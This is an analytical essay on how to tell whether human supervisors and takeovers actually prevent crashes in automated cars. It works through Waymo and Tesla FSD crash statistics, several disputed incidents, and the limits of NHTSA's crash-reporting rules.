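A company that wants only a total, and doesn't care which takeovers were needed, can correct for the errors. If $r$ is the share of takeovers flagged, $s$ the share of needed takeovers that the classifier flags and $e$ the share of unneeded ones that it flags, then the share needed is

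$$q = \frac{r - e}{s - e}.$$

Here this gives $(0.0509 - 0.05)/(0.95 - 0.05) = 0.001$, which is correct, but the company has to know the false-alarm rate $e$ almost perfectly. If it thinks the rate is 4.9% when it is really 5%, its estimate rises to 2.1 needed takeovers per 1,000, more than double the true rate. If it thinks the rate is 5.1%, the estimate is below zero. To measure $e$ to within a tenth of a percentage point, the company would need about 180,000 takeovers that it already knew to be unneeded.

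### Crash rates with and without a supervisor

Comparing crash rates avoids having to judge individual takeovers. In the earlier model, unsupervised cars crash $f$ times per million miles and supervised ones $c = f(1-p) + h$ times. The difference is

$$f - c = fp - h,$$

which is the number of crashes that supervisors prevent per million miles, minus the number they cause. We need only two crash rates, provided that nothing else differs between the two sets of miles.

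Waymo's published data allow a rough estimate of how many contacts operators prevent. In 2019 its supervised cars had 19 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles, or 3.1 per million. In its first million miles with no operator on board, its cars had 20 contacts. Taken at face value, the difference means operators had been preventing about 17 contacts per million miles. That is nearly four times the estimate from Waymo's re-simulations of the supervised miles, which gave 27 prevented contacts, or 4.4 per million miles.

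The gap between the crash rates is too large to be chance, but the absence of operators probably explains only part of it, because the driverless vehicles' contacts weren't the kind of intersection collisions that operators had seemed to prevent.

Waymo's expansion into California may account for some of the rest, since busier streets produce more minor contacts whoever is driving. This makes operators look more useful than they were. The newer software probably makes them look less useful, because a company usually removes its operators after the software has improved. It also tends to remove them first on the roads where the cars do best.

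Crashes caused by other people are also a problem, but mainly for estimating $p$. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that per million miles other drivers run into the car three times, which nobody in it can prevent, and the software would cause two more crashes. A supervisor who prevents 90% of the software's crashes lowers the total from 5 to 3.2. The difference, 1.8, is the correct number of prevented crashes. But the ratio implies that she prevents only 36% of crashes, far below the 90% she prevents among those she can affect.

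The result also applies only to the people who supervised the vehicles. Trained operators who work in shifts and know the company reviews their recordings may catch far more failures than customers on their way home from work. They may also catch far fewer if the job has become dull, and the Uber operator who did not prevent the fatal crash in Tempe was a trained professional.

A poor baseline can even make operators look harmful. If we subtract the pooled crash rate for supervised cars in San Francisco from Waymo's driverless crash rate there, Waymo's operators seem to have caused 1.6 more crashes per million miles than they prevented.

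A fair test would randomly assign operators to some cars and not others, with all the cars running the same software on the same streets at the same hours. A company could do this while introducing a driverless service, when it already believed the cars were safe enough to drive alone. If the true rates were 3.1 contacts per million miles with operators and 7.5 without, as Waymo's 2019 simulations imply, the company would need a little over 4 million miles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Serious crashes are rarer, so a test based on them would need many more miles.

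Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, which began with monitors on board, could provide a similar comparison. The analyst would need miles and crashes for rides with and without a monitor, the dates of software updates, and a list of the times a monitor stopped the car.

California now collects some of the data needed for such a comparison. Companies must report crashes, and each month they must report the miles that every test vehicle drove in automated mode, with separate figures for testing with and without a driver. They don't have to include the software version or the kind of road in the mileage report, so an outsider could calculate both crash rates but couldn't check whether the miles were comparable.

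The minimum mileage for a permit is much too small to compare a car's crash rate with that of human drivers. A company has to complete 50,000 miles of testing with a light vehicle at each stage before moving to the next. A car that crashed as often as San Francisco's human Uber drivers would have a 46% chance of completing those miles without a crash.

### What Tesla's crash rate measures

For Tesla's supervised cars we have $c$ but not $f$, because customers don't drive the same cars on the same roads with nobody supervising. Tesla's figure for the first quarter of 2025, one crash per 7.44 million miles, is about 0.13 per million. What this implies about the software depends almost entirely on how many crashes its drivers prevent. If takeovers cause no crashes, then $f = c/(1-p)$:

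| Share of crashes that drivers prevent | Implied rate with no supervision |
|---|---|
| 50% | One per 3.7 million miles |
| 72%, as on the Volvo test track | One per 2.1 million miles |
| 90.6% | One per 700,000 miles |
| 95% | One per 370,000 miles |
| 99% | One per 74,000 miles |

Tesla compares its figure with one crash per 700,000 miles for the average American driver. On these numbers, the software alone would crash more often than that driver if Tesla's customers prevented more than 90.6% of the crashes it would otherwise have had, and less often if they prevented a smaller share. Nobody outside Tesla knows which is the case, and it can't be worked out from the crash rate.

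The table probably makes the software look worse than it is, because other people cause some of Tesla's crashes and no supervisor could have prevented those. If that were true of half the crashes, the software would match the average driver with customers preventing 95% of the rest. But the comparison may also make the software look better than it is, since Tesla doesn't adjust for traffic, weather or time of day.

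Tesla replied that FSD's collision rates are low partly because the driver can take over. This fairly defends the figure for supervised driving, but not for a car with nobody at the wheel.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within the five seconds before impact. This rule covers most last-second takeovers, including those in which the driver grabs the wheel too late. Because the rule is based on timing rather than cause, it also counts a crash against FSD if the driver swerved into something the car would have missed.

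A longer window, such as the thirty seconds in the federal reporting rules, would include more crashes that began with a software mistake, but also more that had nothing to do with the software.

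## Disputed incidents and what their records support

The public usually hears about a crash or near miss from someone with a stake in it. The manufacturer quotes a line from a log that nobody else can read, or the driver or a lawyer releases a video. Either may be accurate without showing whether the system created the danger or whether a takeover ended it.

### A fully pressed accelerator in Katy, Texas

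The crash that killed Martha Avila in her home in June 2026 is the best documented of these cases, because federal investigators have examined data from the car. Tesla gave its version first, three days after the crash, when its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100%. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he added that the car reached 73 mph and that the accelerator was still pressed after the crash.

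The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (July 15, 2026), supports the main points with data recovered from the Model 3. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right, and security camera footage showed the car going straight into the house.

The override was a takeover, since it took control of acceleration from the system, and it was very probably a cause of the crash. Even at a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², a car turning right at 70 mph needs a curve with a radius of about 120 metres, and no residential junction has room for that. If the driver hadn't pressed the pedal, FSD would have faced an ordinary turn at the end of a quiet street. It might have made a mistake there, but nothing in the published findings suggests that it was about to.

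*Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the findings support Tesla's argument that the driver caused the crash. The findings also give some reason to trust Tesla's statements about pedal positions in other cases. But the NTSB and Tesla were reading data from the same car, so their agreement doesn't come from two independent measurements. Tesla is also a party to the investigation, and the preliminary report doesn't identify who decoded the data. The security footage could provide a separate check on the speed.

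Engadget wrote that the acceleration disabled FSD, but the NTSB wrote only that the driver "overrode" it. In some cars, pressing the accelerator overrides the automation's speed control while the software keeps steering. The NTSB hasn't said whether FSD was still steering in the last few seconds before the crash. At 70 mph this could hardly have changed the outcome, but it would matter in a slower crash, where the software might still have made the turn.

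The data also don't show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He told the authorities he had switched FSD on while changing the music and then passed out, according to Engadget. A pedal sensor gives the same reading for a driver who wants to speed, one who mistakes the accelerator for the brake and one who is unconscious with his foot on it. Authorities found that he never used the brake in the final minutes. For most of that time we can infer little from this, because FSD brakes without anyone touching the brake pedal.

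Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, Covering Katy reported, and his reason for pressing the pedal may matter a great deal in that case. The claim against Tesla may depend instead on what would have happened if the car had blocked full acceleration on a 30 mph street or had stopped when its driver became unresponsive. The NTSB hadn't determined the probable cause when it released its preliminary report.

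Investigators can sometimes test what a system could have done without relying on the manufacturer's log. After a Tesla Model S crashed near Spring, Texas, in April 2021, the NTSB (2021) tested a similar car at the site and found that adaptive cruise control could be switched on there but Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, was not available. Teslarati reported that data later recovered from the crashed car showed the accelerator pressed as far as 98.8% and a top speed of 67 mph in the last five seconds.

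A similar test in Katy could show whether FSD normally takes the right turn. The test would have to use the software version the car had in June, because a newer one might handle the junction differently.

### Four seconds before a barrier in Houston

On August 18, 2025, Justine Saint Amour's Cybertruck hit a concrete barrier where the road divides on a Houston overpass, instead of following the curve to the right. After her lawyers released the dashcam video, Elon Musk wrote that "logs show driver disengaged Autopilot four seconds before crashing".

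Her side accepts that she switched the system off. Her petition, quoted in the CarComplaints article *Tesla Cybertruck Lawsuit*, says that the truck tried to drive straight ahead into the barrier, and that she disengaged the system and took the wheel "but it was too late". The two sides therefore disagree about what the truck was doing before she took over, which Musk's sentence doesn't address.

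Suppose the truck was heading for the barrier without slowing or turning, and the driver grabbed the wheel in alarm but failed to avoid the crash. The system would have created the danger, but the log would show that it was off for the last four seconds before impact. The log would contain the same entry if the truck had been about to follow the curve and she had switched the system off by leaning on the wheel without noticing. In that case, her takeover would have caused the crash.

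Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* argues that the video supports the driver. It describes the truck approaching at what looks like highway speed, with no sign of slowing or turning, and then driving through traffic cones into the barrier. This is a reasonable reading, but part of what it describes happened after Saint Amour had taken over. To show that FSD had missed the curve, a critic would have to find the frame four seconds before impact and show that the truck was already going too fast or should already have begun to turn.

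The lawsuit doesn't give a speed, but at a steady 60 mph the truck would have been about 107 metres from the barrier at that moment. A system that hadn't yet turned the wheel might have been driving normally if the curve began 50 metres before the barrier, but had almost certainly failed if the curve began 150 metres before it.

Four seconds may well be enough to stop, although Electrek says it isn't enough to correct a heavy truck's path at highway speed, "depending on your level of driving". From 60 mph, braking at 7 m/s² takes about 51 metres, so a driver with 107 metres left could wait two seconds and still stop before the barrier. But a driver who has just realised that the car isn't turning will often try to steer, as the drivers on the Volvo test track did, and none of those who crashed there braked. If FSD did miss the curve, the system could have created the danger while the driver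 still had a chance to avoid the crash, and a court may then divide the responsibility between them.

A disengagement four seconds before a crash suggests that the driver was alarmed but doesn't prove it, because drivers switch FSD off for many reasons. The disengagement therefore proves neither Electrek's claim that FSD was failing nor the claim by Tesla's supporters that FSD had nothing to do with the crash.

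The lawsuit also accuses Tesla of failing to provide effective automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking, if switched on, could have acted during the four seconds when Saint Amour was driving. So Tesla would not answer the whole complaint by showing that she was in control.

A record of steering torque and the planned path for the ten seconds before impact would probably settle most of the dispute. The driver can't get even the automation state from her own dashcam video, because the crash happened before the firmware that records it there. Tesla holds any log that exists, and Musk has made one sentence of it public.

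### Cars that approached trains

In August 2026, the car journalist Lei Xing braked as his Tesla approached a railroad crossing whose lights were flashing. "Would have been ran over by the [train] had I not braked," he wrote. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (2026) reports that his dashcam video shows the "Self-Driving" indicator on and a speed of 9 mph. The train was visible and sounding its horn. Xing said the car was running FSD 14.3.7, then the newest version.

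The video supports the claim that Xing's car was still moving towards an active crossing under FSD when he acted, but it doesn't show whether the car would have braked without him. At 9 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 2 metres, so it can brake very late and still stop before the tracks. Xing's car had already slowed down, as we would expect whether it was about to stop or was going to cross carefully.

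His statement is also true only if the train would have reached the crossing while the car was on the tracks. At 9 mph, a car takes about two seconds to clear the width of a train. An analyst could use the video to measure how far the car was from the tracks and when the train arrived, then work out whether the two would have collided at that speed. If not, crossing would still have been a dangerous mistake, but the takeover didn't prevent a collision.

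Xing's claim is more believable given what FSD has done when drivers did not intervene. In March 2026, a Tesla in West Covina, California, hit a lowered crossing barrier at 23 mph. The video of that crash is better evidence of how the software behaves than Xing's video, because the driver did not brake until after the impact. However, Carscoops (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. If he was, he may have overridden the software's braking, so a pedal record is needed in this case too.

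NBC News has documented more than 40 accounts of Teslas failing at railroad crossings, according to Electrek. These accounts show that a failure at Xing's crossing was a realistic possibility, but not how likely it was. Owners rarely publish videos of a car stopping properly for a train, and nobody outside Tesla knows how often FSD has stopped properly. The West Covina car was also running an older version of FSD.

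In another case, in Texas, the danger was over before the car registered a disengagement. A Tesla broke through a railroad gate seconds ahead of a train. In April, Electrek (2026) quoted the car's owner, Brown: "Somehow, the car pushed through to the other side of the tracks." He said he braked only after that, and the screen then showed a message that Autopilot had disengaged. In August, Electrek reported that he had to floor the accelerator to clear the tracks.

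Both descriptions may be true, but the conclusion depends on whether Brown or the software accelerated the car. If Brown floored the accelerator, he took over on the tracks, and this may have saved him. If the software kept driving, he took over only after the train could no longer hit him. The published video shows the car clearing the tracks, which is consistent with either possibility.

If the driver did press the accelerator, the system apparently stayed on as he pressed it. In that case, his takeover would appear to come after the danger had passed in a log that recorded only "on" and "off". The accelerator position over those few seconds would show which account of the crossing is right.

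Regulators can demand such records, but getting them can take time. In its investigation of traffic violations by FSD, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of the 30 seconds before each violation, including the software version and any warnings to the driver. Guessing Headlights' *Dashcam Footage Shows Full Self-Driving Tesla Crashing Through Railroad Crossing Barriers* reports that Tesla said it had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day, a pace that would take about 28 days. Two extensions moved the deadline by seven weeks, from January 19 to March 9, 2026.

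### Videos in which the car is the rescuer

Tesla and its customers also publish videos that they say show FSD preventing a crash. These claims need the same evidence as a driver's claim to have prevented one, because both depend on what would have happened without the intervention.

The owner who posted the intersection clip from October 2026 wrote, "Had I been manually driving this would have resulted in a crash." Teslarati reported that he had expected the other car to stop at its sign and didn't think he would have corrected the mistake in time. Tesla reposted the video with the caption "FSD Supervised preventing T-bone crash".

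The footage shows FSD braking partway across the intersection. It supports the narrower claim that braking at that point, compared with continuing across, probably prevented a crash. An analyst could use the cars' speeds and positions to check whether they would have collided if both had kept going.

The owner was making a different comparison, with himself at the wheel. He would have crashed only if he had set off at about the same moment and then braked too late, and if any automatic emergency braking had also failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances of these three events were 80%, 60% and 70%, each given the ones before it. The chance of a crash would then be about 34%, so his prediction could be sincere and still more likely to be wrong than right.

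Unlike Xing, who was predicting what the software would do, this owner was predicting what he would have done. He knows more about his own habits than Xing does about what FSD would do, but people don't know how fast they would react in an emergency they have never faced. Tesla could test Xing's claim by re-running the software. The best available evidence for the owner's claim would come from testing many drivers in a simulation of the same intersection, since nobody can replay his own reaction.

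FSD also helped create this conflict by starting to cross. Its braking is still impressive, and a person might have made the same mistake. But anyone who counts the braking as a crash prevented by FSD should also count the cases in which FSD enters a conflict that a more cautious driver would have avoided.

In another video, the system may have caused the emergency by reacting late. A driver on Interstate 95 in South Carolina wrote that FSD had saved his life by veering left when the car in front braked hard. Futurism concluded from the same footage that the Tesla had ample time to slow down but braked at the last second, then swerved needlessly and almost went into a ditch.

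Futurism's judgment that the car wasn't going to hit the SUV is also a prediction. The gap and closing speed in the video would show whether braking alone was enough. If it wasn't, the swerve prevented a collision, but an earlier reaction might have made the swerve unnecessary. The driver later wrote that he and FSD had "noticed at the same time". If so, FSD didn't detect the danger before he did, although it may have acted faster.

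The evidence is weaker still for a set of dashcam videos, reportedly from Utah, that seem to show a Tesla moving slightly aside before a speeding car passed it and crashed. According to The Free Press Journal, the woman who posted them said the Tesla belonged to her brother's friend and was "on self drive". An account that reposted the footage described the Tesla edging towards the shoulder of an exit ramp while the other car passed on its left. The Free Press Journal found no police report or statement from Tesla, and couldn't confirm the date or location.

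Nobody has confirmed that FSD was on. If it was, the small movement may have been its normal path along the ramp. An analyst could check this by running the same software on a similar Tesla down the ramp several times with no car behind it. If the Tesla edges towards the shoulder every time, the speeding car probably did not cause the movement. If it never does, the claim becomes more plausible, but the analyst would still have to show that the speeding car would have hit a Tesla that stayed where it was.

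### Crashes reported to the federal government

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the US federal crash-reporting rule, requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A crash can therefore be reportable even if the automation was off at impact, which avoids part of the argument about who was driving. This version took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

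In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA decided to keep the 30-second window because control takes time to pass between the person and the automation, and drivers can be confused about which of them is driving. A driver who thinks the car is steering when it isn't may do nothing until it leaves the road. The rule therefore also treats a system as engaged if someone tried to switch it on during the window and the attempt failed. NHTSA added that a different window would make it harder to compare new reports with old ones.

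The Houston disengagement falls well within the reporting window. But a report shows only that the automation was in use shortly before the crash, and doesn't mean that NHTSA blames the automation.

For a Level 2 system such as FSD, the crash must also have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The manufacturer must then report the crash within five days of learning of it. The Katy crash qualifies because someone died. The available accounts of the Houston crash describe injuries to the driver's back and neck but don't establish whether anyone went to hospital or whether an airbag deployed.

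Until June 2025, a manufacturer also had to report a Level 2 crash if a vehicle had to be towed. The Houston crash would probably have qualified on that ground if it had happened two months earlier. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticised NHTSA for dropping this requirement, and said many companies had already been drastically underreporting crashes.

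The rule probably doesn't cover the other incidents here. Xing's car didn't hit anything, and neither did the cars in the videos of FSD apparently saving its driver. Brown's car hit a railroad gate, which counts as a crash, but he was unhurt, and hitting a gate doesn't by itself require a Level 2 report. If a driverless taxi had hit the same gate, its operator would have had to report it, because the rules for Levels 3 to 5 also cover crashes that damage only property.

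Some commenters on the rule asked NHTSA to also require reports of near misses and successful automated interventions. The agency replied that this would increase the burden on companies. That is a fair objection to reporting every near miss, since there must be many. But without these reports, the federal data contain almost none of the cases in which a takeover prevented a collision.

NHTSA also declined to require independent checks of what companies report. It said the reports are an early warning, that receiving them quickly matters, and that it investigates further where necessary. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash and the software version confidential. The public may therefore be able to learn that FSD was on within 30 seconds of a crash, but not what it was doing.

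### When the car takes control back

Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, which began reaching cars in September 2026, makes it harder to say what would have happened without a takeover, because the car may act again after the driver has switched FSD off. According to Teslarati (2026), it can switch FSD back on if the driver seems to have switched it off by accident, and it can also step in before a frontal collision or when the driver seems inattentive. It steps in before a collision only on highways, at speeds below 85 mph, when braking alone may not be enough, the car detects no pedestrians or cyclists, and the road isn't slippery.

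The feature works only in cars with Tesla's HW4 computer, and only when the owner has access to FSD and automatic emergency braking is on. The car chimes when the danger has passed and it is returning control to the driver.

If a driver switches FSD off four seconds before reaching a barrier, and the car switches it back on at 1.5 seconds and steers clear, her takeover did not prevent a collision, even though none followed. The takeover was also unneeded if FSD would have made the same manoeuvre without her intervention. It may even have been harmful if FSD, left on, would have turned earlier and more gently. An analyst therefore has to compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if FSD had stayed on throughout, and with what would have happened if the driver had kept control after taking over.

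The trigger for accidental disengagement adds a further difficulty, because the software has to infer whether the driver meant to take over. A driver might nudge the wheel to stop the car drifting towards a truck that the software hasn't detected. If the software treats the nudge as accidental and resumes, the car may return to the same path, and she would have to take over again. The record would then show two takeovers, and the second might be needed even if one would have been enough in an older car.

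In late September, an owner posted a video and wrote that FSD had "reengaged itself just as I was about to hit a curb". Teslarati thinks the car acted because he seemed inattentive or had apparently switched FSD off by accident. If he did switch it off by accident, the disengagement created the danger, and reengaging FSD restored what would have happened had he left it on. The video is good evidence that the car can act after a takeover, but showing that he was going to hit the curb would require a record of the steering before and after FSD reengaged.

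Crash reports will also become harder to interpret. If a person has been driving for an hour and the car switches FSD on half a second before impact, FSD was engaged within both the 30-second window and Tesla's own five-second window. Read literally, both rules would associate the crash with FSD, even though it was switched on only to help. FSD being on at impact will then be no better evidence of who created the danger than FSD being off. To tell these crashes apart, a record needs to include the time of every change of control and whether the person or the car started it.

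The table gives the most that the public record supports for six of the incidents, and a claim that goes beyond it.

| Incident | Public record | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katy, June 2026 | The NTSB's preliminary summary of data from the car; security video | The driver overrode FSD by fully pressing the accelerator, and the car hit the house at over 70 mph | He meant to speed |
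| Houston, August 2025 | Dashcam video; Musk's sentence about the log | The driver switched the system off before the crash, as both sides say | FSD played no part because it was off at impact |
| Railroad crossing, August 2026 | Dashcam video with speed and automation state | FSD was moving towards an active crossing at 9 mph when the driver braked | The train would have hit the car if he hadn't braked |
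| Texas railroad gate, reported April 2026 | Video; the owner's account | The car broke through the gate and cleared the tracks ahead of the train | He took over only when the screen reported a disengagement |
| Intersection, October 2026 | Dashcam video; the owner's account | The car stopped partway across and let the other car pass | The owner would have crashed if he had been driving |
| Utah exit ramp, date unconfirmed | Three videos; a second-hand account | A speeding car passed the Tesla without hitting it | FSD saw the car coming and moved out of its way |
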